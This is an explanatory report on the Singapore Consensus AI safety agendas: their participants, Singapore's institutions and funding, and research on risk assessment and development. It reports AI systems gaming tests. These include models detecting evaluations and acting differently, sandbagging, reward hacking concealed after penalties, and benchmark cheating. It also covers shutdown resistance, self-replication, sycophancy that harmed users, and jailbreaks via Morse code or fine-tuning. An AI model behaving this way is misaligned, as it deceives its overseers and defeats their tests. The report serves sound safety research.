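The participant list includes few groups working on present-day harms. The clearest example is Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's non-profit, which organises public tests of AI systems for bias and other everyday failures. The list includes no trade union, child-protection charity, consumer group or civil rights organisation. By a rough classification, about two-thirds of the 27 people from non-profits worked for organisations mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, including METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Palisade Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

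Several academics on the list study current harms, and the agenda includes research on how AI affects jobs, privacy and misinformation, even though the organisations that campaign on these subjects did not take part. The meeting lacked people who deal with the victims, and who might have argued that some of these problems deserve more than one entry in a long agenda.

### The 2026 meeting

Bengio and colleagues again report more than 100 contributors, this time from 13 countries. The most important newcomers were four Chinese companies: Alibaba, which releases the open-weight Qwen models; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Huawei, which makes chips as well as models; and Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay. The contributors also include India's IT ministry.

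This closed the gap in participation by large Chinese technology companies. The same edition made open-weight models one of its three critical priorities, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. Research on durable safeguards is of limited use if the only developers discussing it are American companies that mostly keep their best models closed.

The arrival of a ministry from India, a country of 1.4 billion people, improved the global South's presence, but it does not represent the countries that have neither an AI safety institute nor a company training large models. Teo acknowledged this problem when she opened the meeting and asked the AI community to broaden participation, saying that few countries shape frontier AI but many will feel its effects. She said smaller countries should not be "passive consumers" of technology developed elsewhere. She also welcomed the UN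 Development Programme (UNDP), which was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local non-profit, to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That connection may carry the results to governments that had nobody at the meeting, but it does less to change the agenda, since UNDP staff are unlikely to know which failures matter most to, for example, a Kenyan hospital using a chatbot in Swahili.

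The leadership changed less than the wider group did. Eight members returned to the 2026 steering committee, and six joined. The new members included Wan Sie Lee of IMDA, from the host's government, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American developers founded. The 2025 list included no equivalent body for the Chinese companies. Concordia AI, which had two places on the secretariat, is a non-profit.

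### What a name on the list shows

A listed name shows that the person took part and, usually, that their employer did not object to this being public. That is only modest evidence of the company's support. OpenAI and Meta did not adopt the agenda by sending Heidecke and Hilbert, respectively. Nobody has published evidence that any company changed its research budget because an employee attended. One Anthropic researcher's participation does not justify writing that the company "backed" the Singapore Consensus, and that researcher was not among the authors seven weeks later.

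Attendance is a somewhat stronger signal for a safety institute, because officials rarely travel abroad for a meeting on their own subject without their managers' approval. Besides Singapore's own AISI, institutes from the UK, Japan, South Korea and France attended, which suggests that they thought the exercise worthwhile. It does not show that they approved the text.

Participation is even weaker evidence of the position of a government as a whole. In September 2026 Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries called for international oversight of the most advanced AI models, including common standards and ways of verifying that developers meet them. The United States and China did not join, and Singapore was the only Asian signatory, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. Japan and South Korea were therefore not signatories, although both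 had sent safety institute staff to the 2025 meeting. Nor was India, whose IT ministry appears in the 2026 edition. Presidents and prime ministers from Finland and Norway started the initiative, but neither country has an institution on the 2025 list.

A government can reasonably support the Consensus, which is a research agenda, and refuse the declaration, which was a political commitment. American and Chinese leaders pledged further talks on AI safety the same week. But using the Singapore lists to predict which governments would endorse international oversight would have given the wrong answer for most of Asia.

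## What Singapore's agencies and universities did

Singapore's officials ran the process, and its universities mainly contributed scientists, who joined as experts. The organisers do not credit any university with hosting the 2025 meeting, paying for it or lending staff. IMDA held the 2026 meeting in a hotel on Sentosa, and nobody from a university sat on that year's secretariat.

### The officials

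IMDA organised the meetings and helped with the writing through its two writing coordinators. By 2026 the agency had ten people on the list of contributors, up from four, and six of the ten had roles in steering, writing or running the process.

Wan Sie Lee, the IMDA official on the steering committee, is also executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up to promote the testing of AI applications. The agenda calls for more research on independent testing, and the foundation works with companies that sell such testing.

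The Ministry of Digital Development and Information had a more political role. At the 2025 meeting, Teo said she hoped the day would lead to further technical collaboration. She also wanted it to inform policy discussions, including a meeting of digital ministers a month later at ATxSummit, the government's technology conference. The participants kept policy research out of the Consensus, but Teo evidently wanted something ministers abroad could use.

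### A safety institute inside a university

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that opened at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in June 2022 to work on "trust technologies", such as ways of analysing data without exposing private information. IMDA designated it as the country's safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The AI summit in Seoul ended the same day.

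IMDA is the "overall government agency" for the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to the institute's *About Us* page. It develops baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes and governments, while the centre leads the technical work. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's research funder, have funded the centre through a S$50 million grant since October 2022.

The S$50 million grant is older than both the institute and the Consensus. It also pays for privacy research, help for companies developing products and the training of 100 specialists, so not all of it is for AI safety. IMDA oversees the institute, helps fund it and organised the conference, so the institute's support for the Consensus is not an independent endorsement.

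The institute has its own research programme, much of it on languages other than English. It and its Canadian counterpart studied whether AI "judges", models that grade other models' answers, grade consistently across languages. It also worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks. These projects suit a country with four official languages and address a weakness in safety testing, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Malay or Tamil.

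Kwok Yan Lam, an NTU professor who heads the Digital Trust Centre, was the only contributor listed under the institute's name in 2025. Nobody is listed under it in 2026, when IMDA's much larger group presumably represented Singapore's official safety work.

### The scientists

The table below counts contributors from Singapore's public bodies and universities, using the lists at the front of the two editions (Song and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues).

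| Institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infocomm Media Development Authority | 4 | 10 |
| Ministry of Digital Development and Information | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber Security Agency | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 1 | 0 |
| National University of Singapore (NUS) | 3 | 5 |
| Nanyang Technological University (NTU) | 2 | 3 |
| Singapore Management University (SMU) | 1 | 3 |
| Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) | 0 | 1 |
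| A*STAR | 1 | 0 |
| AI Singapore | 1 | 1 |

The four universities had 12 people in 2026, up from six in 2025. Yong Kiam Tan appears under NTU in the table for both years, although he also listed A*STAR in 2026.

NTU had the most influence over the first edition, through Luke Ong's seat on the planning committee. Ong is a computer scientist known for work on the mathematics of programming languages and on proving that programs behave correctly.

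NUS sent Mohan Kankanhalli, Anthony Tung and Bryan Low in 2025, and all three returned in 2026, when Kankanhalli also joined the steering committee. Djordje Žikelić was SMU's only contributor in 2025 and returned with two colleagues in 2026. SUTD joined in 2026 with Wenxuan Zhang.

AI Singapore is a national research programme that the National Research Foundation supports and NUS hosts (AI Singapore, 2026). It gives out grants and builds SEA-LION, a family of open language models for Southeast Asian languages, so its contributors, William Tjhi in 2025 and Leslie Teo in 2026, were the closest thing Singapore had to representatives of a model developer.

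### Three pieces of their research

**Kankanhalli and the limits of truthfulness.** Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Kankanhalli tried to prove that no amount of training can remove the problem entirely. They treated a language model as a program that answers every question, and the truth as a rule that some program could compute. They put all possible models in one list and constructed a rule whose correct answer to question *n* differs from the answers of the first *n* models. The tenth model is therefore wrong on question 10 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from the question that matches its place in the list onwards.

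The proof is sound, but its practical significance is disputable. The rule it uses was designed only to defeat the models, so the proof does not show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or history. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a failure. Adam Kalai of OpenAI, who contributed to the 2025 text, and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise declined to answer would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that researchers should work on getting models to recognise when to decline, since nobody can build one that answers everything correctly.

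**Žikelić's work on proving controllers safe.** Much of the agenda's verification section concerns ways of showing that a system meets its specification. Žikelić worked on this problem with Mathias Lechner, Thomas Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee before he moved to SMU. Their *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2023) is about a machine that must reach a goal without entering a forbidden state, in partly random surroundings.

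They trained two neural networks, one to control the machine and one to give each state a danger score. Suppose the designer wants a 95 per cent guarantee. The score then has to satisfy three conditions:

- it is never negative, and it is at most 1 wherever the machine may start;
- it is at least 20 in every forbidden state;
- until the machine reaches the goal, the score falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, as long as it is no higher than 20.

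A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and tends to fall has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The machine therefore stays out of the forbidden states with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It also reaches its goal, because the score cannot keep falling forever. For a guarantee of probability *p*, the threshold is 1/(1 − *p*) instead of 20.

Testing a neural network on examples cannot establish these conditions for every state. The program therefore checks a fine grid of states and covers the gaps between them using a limit on how quickly the functions can change. When a check fails, the program adds the failing state to the training data and tries again. The method worked on three simulated control tasks, including an inverted pendulum.

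This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but it is hard to extend to chatbots. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. The designer also needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a precise definition of the forbidden states. Nobody has either for a chatbot, whose surroundings include its users.

**Low and checking whether a model has forgotten.** "Unlearning" means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues recommend research on it for open-weight models. It can be hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Testers usually measure the model's performance on the removed material, but a model may do well because it learned something similar from other data.

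Low's group at NUS proposed a different test in *WaterDrum* (2025), by Xinyang Lu, Xinyuan Niu and colleagues. Each data owner adds a statistical watermark, a pattern of word choices that readers don't notice, to their text before the developer trains on it. The trained model tends to reproduce this pattern in its output. After unlearning, a tester measures how much of that owner's watermark remains. Lu and colleagues found that this test could show how much of an owner's data still influenced the model even when the retained text closely resembled the removed text, a case in which the usual measures can fail.

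The test only works on data that was watermarked beforehand, so it is practical for a company whose customers may later withdraw their data. It would do little for pathogen-making instructions that a developer scraped from the web years ago, which is the case that matters most for open-weight models.

These papers show what the Singaporean scientists already knew when they joined the Consensus. None of the papers resulted from it, since the latest dates from the month IMDA released it.

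### Whether local money followed

By early October 2026, no Singaporean public body had publicly credited the Consensus with prompting a grant call or a research centre. Several grant calls and centres covered closely related subjects, but their dates or wording suggest other origins.

The nearest match is AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), a joint call for technical researchers and social scientists. One of its four themes is the control of AI agents, with alignment and safety as a sub-theme. Each project can receive up to S$1.2 million over three years, of which S$900,000 goes to the technical side. AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the meeting, so the themes were already fixed. Applicants could still have used the Consensus when writing their proposals, since submissions were open from 22 May to 22 July.

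The largest sum is for the national AI research plan that Teo announced in January 2026. The government will spend more than S$1 billion between 2025 and 2030, partly on new research centres in priority areas that include responsible AI, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The ministry's announcement did not mention the Consensus or say how much would go to responsible AI. Responsible AI was already a priority before the Consensus. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* traces it, along with Singapore's other research priorities, to a National Research Foundation report of 2021–2022.

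The NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute offers smaller grants, of up to S$250,000 for up to two years, through a *Seed Grant Call* that opened in September 2026. "Responsible and Safe AI" is one of the call's 12 areas. Winners must seek outside funding worth at least ten times their grant within 24 months, which means at least S$2.5 million for a researcher who takes the full amount. This requirement could benefit the Consensus, since researchers seeking such sums can cite its international list of priorities. The institute does not mention the Consensus in its call either.

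New appointments of safety researchers would be harder to trace to the Consensus, because universities rarely explain publicly why they hired someone.

Some influence of this quiet kind is likely, because the people who helped write the agenda also advise on research in Singapore. But Bengio and colleagues wrote that the purpose of the 2026 edition was to drive public and private investment in safety research, and the host government has not visibly set aside money for it. When Teo spoke in May 2026 of offers to fund the projects, she did not name the funders or say that Singapore was one of them. The best defence of the government is that it was already paying for related work under five-year plans, and a new fund with "Consensus" in its name might only have relabelled that work.

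At the 2026 meeting, Singapore announced a programme to accredit private companies that test AI systems. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Asia and names six firms that have shown interest. The programme is meant to raise standards in an existing market and does not fund research. People from four of the six firms (AIDX, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan) contributed to one edition of the Consensus or the other. These firms know the practical problems of testing better than most academics do, and they stand to gain if governments and customers come to expect independent tests.

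### Arrivals from outside the state

The Singapore AI Safety Hub already existed when the first meeting took place, so the Consensus did not create it, but it did give the hub a larger role. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) lists Miro Plueckebaum, who also worked at Oxford, as the hub's founder. The hub had one contributor in 2025 and four in 2026, counting Clement Neo, who listed it alongside his own organisation. In between, it helped run the workshop on revising the text.

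FAR.AI's Singapore office is more likely to be a consequence of the Consensus. The American non-profit, whose co-founder Adam Gleave contributed to both editions, opened the office on 30 July 2026. The press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) describes it as FAR.AI's first office outside the United States and its planned centre for Asia. FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026) quotes Edward Yee, its chief growth officer, praising the country's "technical ambition, institutional depth, and serious commitment to responsible AI", and reports that FAR.AI had worked with IMDA. FAR.AI was interested in Singapore before the Consensus, as its workshop during ICLR shows, but two rounds of work with IMDA's officials probably made the decision easier. Singapore's universities now have technical safety researchers nearby all year.

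## The agenda on assessing risk

The Singapore Consensus sorts technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers specifying, building and verifying a system before release, and control covers monitoring it afterwards and intervening when something goes wrong. Under defence in depth, the areas back each other up, so a monitor may still catch a fault that testers missed. The paper shows the areas as overlapping circles because some research belongs to more than one.

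The Singapore Consensus uses a bioweapons filter as its example of an overlap between areas, but misprints the area numbers. The correct numbers follow from its definitions. Suppose a company puts such a filter between its users and its language model. If "the system" means only the language model, the filter sits outside the system and intervenes in its use, so it is a control measure (area 3). If "the system" means the whole product, the filter is part of the system, and building it is development (area 2). In both cases, counting how many dangerous questions get past the filter is risk assessment (area 1).

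The choice also affects what a safety test can establish. Testing the finished product measures the model and the filter together, but anyone who steals the model or downloads an open-weight one gets it without the filter. A good result for the product is therefore weak evidence about the model alone. The revised edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), hosted by Singapore AISI, calls for evaluators to record which version they tested, in what environment, how they drew out its abilities, and what they assumed when inferring risk from its behaviour.

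### From a test score to a decision

A risk threshold is a level of risk at which a developer or government has to do something specific, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so people usually define the threshold by something measurable, such as a test score. Song and colleagues give the example of a system that can substantially help criminals with cyberattacks, which a developer may consider unacceptable. They also think rivals have reason to share their thresholds. How well a threshold works depends on the quality of the test behind it, and most of the agenda on assessment aims to improve those tests.

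The agenda starts with audits and benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Small choices in how a test is designed can change the result a great deal. For example, Song and colleagues cite work showing that tests of an AI system's values give very different answers depending on simple features of the experiment. Developers can also train on questions they have seen, so somebody has to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

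Benchmarks cannot measure what happens once millions of people use a system, so the agenda proposes forecasting and field tests, which include analysing usage data, paying outsiders to find faults, and releasing systems gradually. The 2026 text adds Dai and colleagues' study of a ChatGPT forum. The study found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply there almost six months before the mainstream media covered the problem, so a company reading the forum could have acted earlier.

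Developers sometimes have to choose between taking a precaution that may be useless and waiting for clear evidence of harm until it may be too late to act. Song and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from nuclear safety and aviation. One is the event tree, in which an analyst starts from a single failure, estimates how likely each later safeguard is to work, and multiplies the probabilities along every branch. If a filter misses one dangerous request in ten, and a monitor misses one in ten of those, one dangerous request in 100 gets through.

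That calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently. A trick that gets past the filter may also get past the monitor, especially if the company built both from the same model, in which case the true figure could be close to one in ten. This is one reason the agenda includes whole-system safety, which covers how the parts of a system work together and how the company around it behaves. An engineer who notices alarming behaviour needs a way to reach senior managers, who need a reason to listen. The 2026 writers say that few organisations audit this.

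### Three kinds of validity

Metrology, the science of measurement, had its own section in 2025. Song and colleagues wrote that existing AI tests are often weak in three respects:

- **Internal validity:** whether a test measures a real ability and not just skill at taking the test.
- **External validity:** whether the result holds in the real world.
- **Construct validity:** whether the test captures the abstract thing it is supposed to measure, such as deception or a tendency to seek power.

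A multiple-choice virology exam could fail to measure risk in three ways. A model might find the right answers by ruling out implausible ones. It might know the answers but be of little help to someone working in a lab. And knowledge of virology may be a poor indicator of danger, since most people who have it are harmless.

When a developer doesn't know how accurate its risk measurements are, it has to leave a large safety margin, which may mean holding back a harmless model. The usual methods for quantifying risk come from insurance. Song and colleagues note that these methods work well for damage that can be measured in money but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

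### An uplift study in a laboratory

An uplift study compares people who have an AI system with people who don't, to measure how much the system adds to what they could already do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial tested the models rather than the filtered products.

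For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues preregistered the number of people who completed the three core tasks as the main outcome.

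| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main result, but very few participants finished. If two more members of the AI group had done so, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps of every task. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after the fact, which gave the last row of the table. They put the probability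 that AI helps on a typical task at about 86 per cent.

If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success, the best estimate of 1.42 would fall below it, but the interval includes both no help and more than a doubling. The developer would release the model if it went by the best estimate, but not if it went by the upper end of the interval. A larger trial would narrow the interval and make the two less likely to lead to different decisions.

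The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, although they did well on biology benchmarks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Benchmark scores alone would not have revealed this large gap between test performance and practical help to novices. The trial doesn't show what AI does for people with some training, and the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the trial's two funders, later had a seat on the steering committee in Singapore. It was consulted on parts of the design, but random assignment, blind judging and advance registration left little room for a funder to influence the result.

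The 2026 writers wrongly cite the trial as an example of AI labs testing whether models help people plan biological attacks. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, and it tested laboratory work. The writers omit its result but report that leading models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols. Readers who see only the virology finding will probably overestimate how much AI helped novices in 2025.

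### Capabilities, propensities and outside evaluators

Song and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware but almost never does poses a different risk from one that writes it whenever a user asks. Testers need to measure both, and they can easily miss an ability that only unusual requests bring out. One system reliably gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and researchers found this out only after its release.

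Testing can show that a model does something dangerous, but it rarely proves that a model won't. If a tester sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At a million requests a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures daily. The risk is greater with attackers, who do not choose requests at random. The 2026 writers therefore call the worst behaviour that testers find a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They suggest testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, or after small changes to its parameters.

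Companies may not be the best judges of their own models, so the agenda also includes infrastructure that lets outsiders test them. Ideally, the testing would be double-blind. The evaluators could not directly access the model's parameters, so they could not steal the model, and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, so it could not train the model to pass them. Song and colleagues consider this feasible but leave open how much access each kind of test needs. Some of the best ways to check whether a model is hiding something involve looking at its internal workings, and in a double-blind setup these checks would have to be run on the evaluators' behalf.

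### Models that recognise a test

The 2026 edition merges the seven assessment topics into five. Metrology no longer has its own section, and benchmarks and dangerous capabilities now share one with evaluation awareness, which Song and colleagues had not discussed under risk assessment. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test no longer predicts its behavior in real use. The 2026 edition cites Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

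Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability directly by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family. One weakness of the method is that the models were told to look for tests, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question on its own.

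Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. The finding came from Clement Neo's organisation, Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

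It is less clear how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. In a study of 37 open-weight models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability to detect a test was only weakly related to how much its behaviour changed or how easily researchers could manipulate its awareness. Some models were mainly recognising the format of exam questions. When the researchers mixed up format and purpose, the best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes other results that conflict. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while in another it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

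OpenAI researchers found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of the usual worry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

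Another result is in the expected direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added one line telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed. Together, these findings mean that testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, because they do not know the direction of the error.

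Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, should worry anyone who relies on thresholds. A model that did so on a test of dangerous abilities would stay below the threshold, and its developer would release it with too few safeguards. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic treats this as a possibility in its 2026 risk report. The company has been making its tests more realistic by starting them from real internal transcripts, but it does not consider this enough. OpenAI has warned that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

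Checking whether models mention being tested won't solve the problem either. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell anyway. The 2026 writers recommend removing the cues that give a test away, monitoring for suspicious behaviour during it, and designing controls that models find hard to evade. All three are sensible, but removing cues works only if testers stay ahead of models' ability to detect them, and there is little sign that they are doing so.

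### "No longer rule out"

The other big change since 2025 is that several developers say their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse. For cyberattacks, "high" means that a model could automate a whole operation or find and exploit weaknesses useful in a real one. Several developers have also said that they can't rule out a high risk of misuse for biological weapons. The 2026 writers think that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years".

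A model that fails an easy test almost certainly can't do a harder, more dangerous task, provided that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. That inference let developers judge earlier models safe with little testing. Once models pass the easy tests, the developer has lost its evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger, and it has to decide whether to err toward caution or toward release. This is why the 2026 document calls for harder cyber tests, more uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't contradict the developers, since it tested older models and measured only what novices could do.

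### Loss of control

On loss of control, Song and colleagues also quoted the International AI Safety Report's finding of a "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk". They divided the question into capabilities and propensities. The capabilities include evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. Propensities are how often and why systems use those capabilities against their developers' wishes.

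The 2026 text keeps the judgement that current capabilities are insufficient, in almost the same words, but drops the quotation about consensus and the passage on how far experts disagree. The tone of the surrounding discussion has also changed. The text cites experiments on self-replication, resistance to shutdown and agents that improve their own supporting software, which it describes as evidence about components and not about full loss of control. It also describes existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

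The 2026 edition also widens the definition of loss of control. The 2025 text gave artificial general intelligence as its example of a system that might escape control, and the 2026 edition omits it. The new edition adds two routes that don't require an AI system to resist human control. People could deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or institutions could gradually hand over so much economic and political influence to AI that humans can no longer take it back.

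The claim that today's systems can't escape human control is compatible with the 2026 document's description of highly autonomous systems as "an imminent concern", but together the two give decision-makers little guidance. Assessing the risk of losing control is still more prediction than empirical science, according to the document. Its summary for officials calls for clear, practical red lines, but its section on loss of control does not propose any.

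## The agenda on building trustworthy systems

For the development stage, Song and colleagues borrowed a sequence from safety engineering. Engineers specify how a system should behave, validate that people need this behaviour, design and build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. The 2025 glossary sums up validation as "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?"

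Suppose a retailer wants a customer-service chatbot that answers questions, deals with complaints and pays refunds. Nobody can write a formula for good service, so the developers train the chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from the customer. In practice, that reward is the specification. The chatbot learns to tell customers that their complaint is justified and their refund is on its way, whether or not either is true, because customers like to hear it. It passes verification because it earns the approval the developers specified. The retailer could have caught the fault through validation, for example by asking customers a month later whether the refund arrived.

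### Writing the specification

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its developers scored its programming work, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developers trained it not to make such plans, it kept making them and learned to hide them. Penalising visible signs of reward hacking can therefore leave developers with the same behaviour and less evidence of it.

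The 2025 text proposes two remedies. Developers could attack a specification the way testers attack a finished system, looking for unusual cases in which it rewards bad behaviour. They could also use an "assistance game", in which the system treats the person's goal as unknown and gathers evidence about it. A chatbot built that way would ask whether a customer with a broken kettle wants a replacement or a refund, instead of guessing which answer will please them. The 2026 edition points out that an assistance game assumes there is a goal to discover, but people's preferences can be incomplete, and a conversation can change them. For example, a chatbot could, in a sense, satisfy the customer by persuading them to want whatever is cheapest.

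Even one person's preferences can conflict. A customer may tell the chatbot on Monday to refuse any order above £100, then demand on Friday that it place one. Song and colleagues note that existing methods assume preferences are fixed and consistent. They call for accepted ways of resolving such conflicts and for tools that help people reflect on what they want, but they don't have a method for either.

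They call disagreement between people a "fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest borrowing procedures that people already accept, such as voting. Social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose three equal groups of customers rank three ways of turning down a refund:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
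| A | Blunt refusal | Gentle refusal | Hand over to staff |
| B | Gentle refusal | Hand over to staff | Blunt refusal |
| C | Hand over to staff | Blunt refusal | Gentle refusal |

Two groups out of three prefer a blunt refusal to a gentle one, two prefer a gentle one to a handover, and two prefer a handover to a blunt refusal. Whichever the retailer chooses, two-thirds of its customers would have preferred something else. A vote settles the matter only if people accept the voting rule. The 2026 edition adds a warning about "pluralism washing", in which technical work on balancing opinions distracts from the question of who has power over the system. For example, the retailer might let customers vote on the chatbot's tone but not on the refund policy.

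The first edition gave pandering to users as an example of a subtle error in a specification. The second edition says that this behaviour has led to psychosis, mental health crises and suicide among users. Some developers have begun to publish their models' specifications, sometimes calling them "constitutions". This helps with validation, because outsiders can object to what a company is aiming for. Checking whether the model follows the document is part of verification.

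### Training data and open-weight models

Most retailers don't train their own language models. A retailer might instead download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. People who want to cause harm can do the same. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data could often undo the best available safeguards. As a direction for future work, they suggested changing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

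Earlier claims of success had not held up well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to survive rigorous attempts to break it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later tests the method struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. One explanation is that safety training mostly makes shallow changes that leave the model's underlying abilities intact, so a little retraining can make them usable again.

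O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Their program searched every training document for terms associated with hazardous biology, and more than 91 per cent of the documents passed without further checks. A small classifier could then judge the rest. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text, and then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed.

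The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the models originally, so the result is weak evidence of how they would fare against an attacker with a large budget. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the conversation. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with that. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

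The models were small and the test questions were only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but the result changed the agenda. The 2026 edition, of which Casper is a lead writer, treats careful selection of training data as the state of the art for making open-weight models resist tampering, and presents it to officials as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which capabilities this works for. Several hundred steps of retraining still undo unlearning, and developers rarely test what an open model could do after someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm.

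### Hostile inputs and false answers

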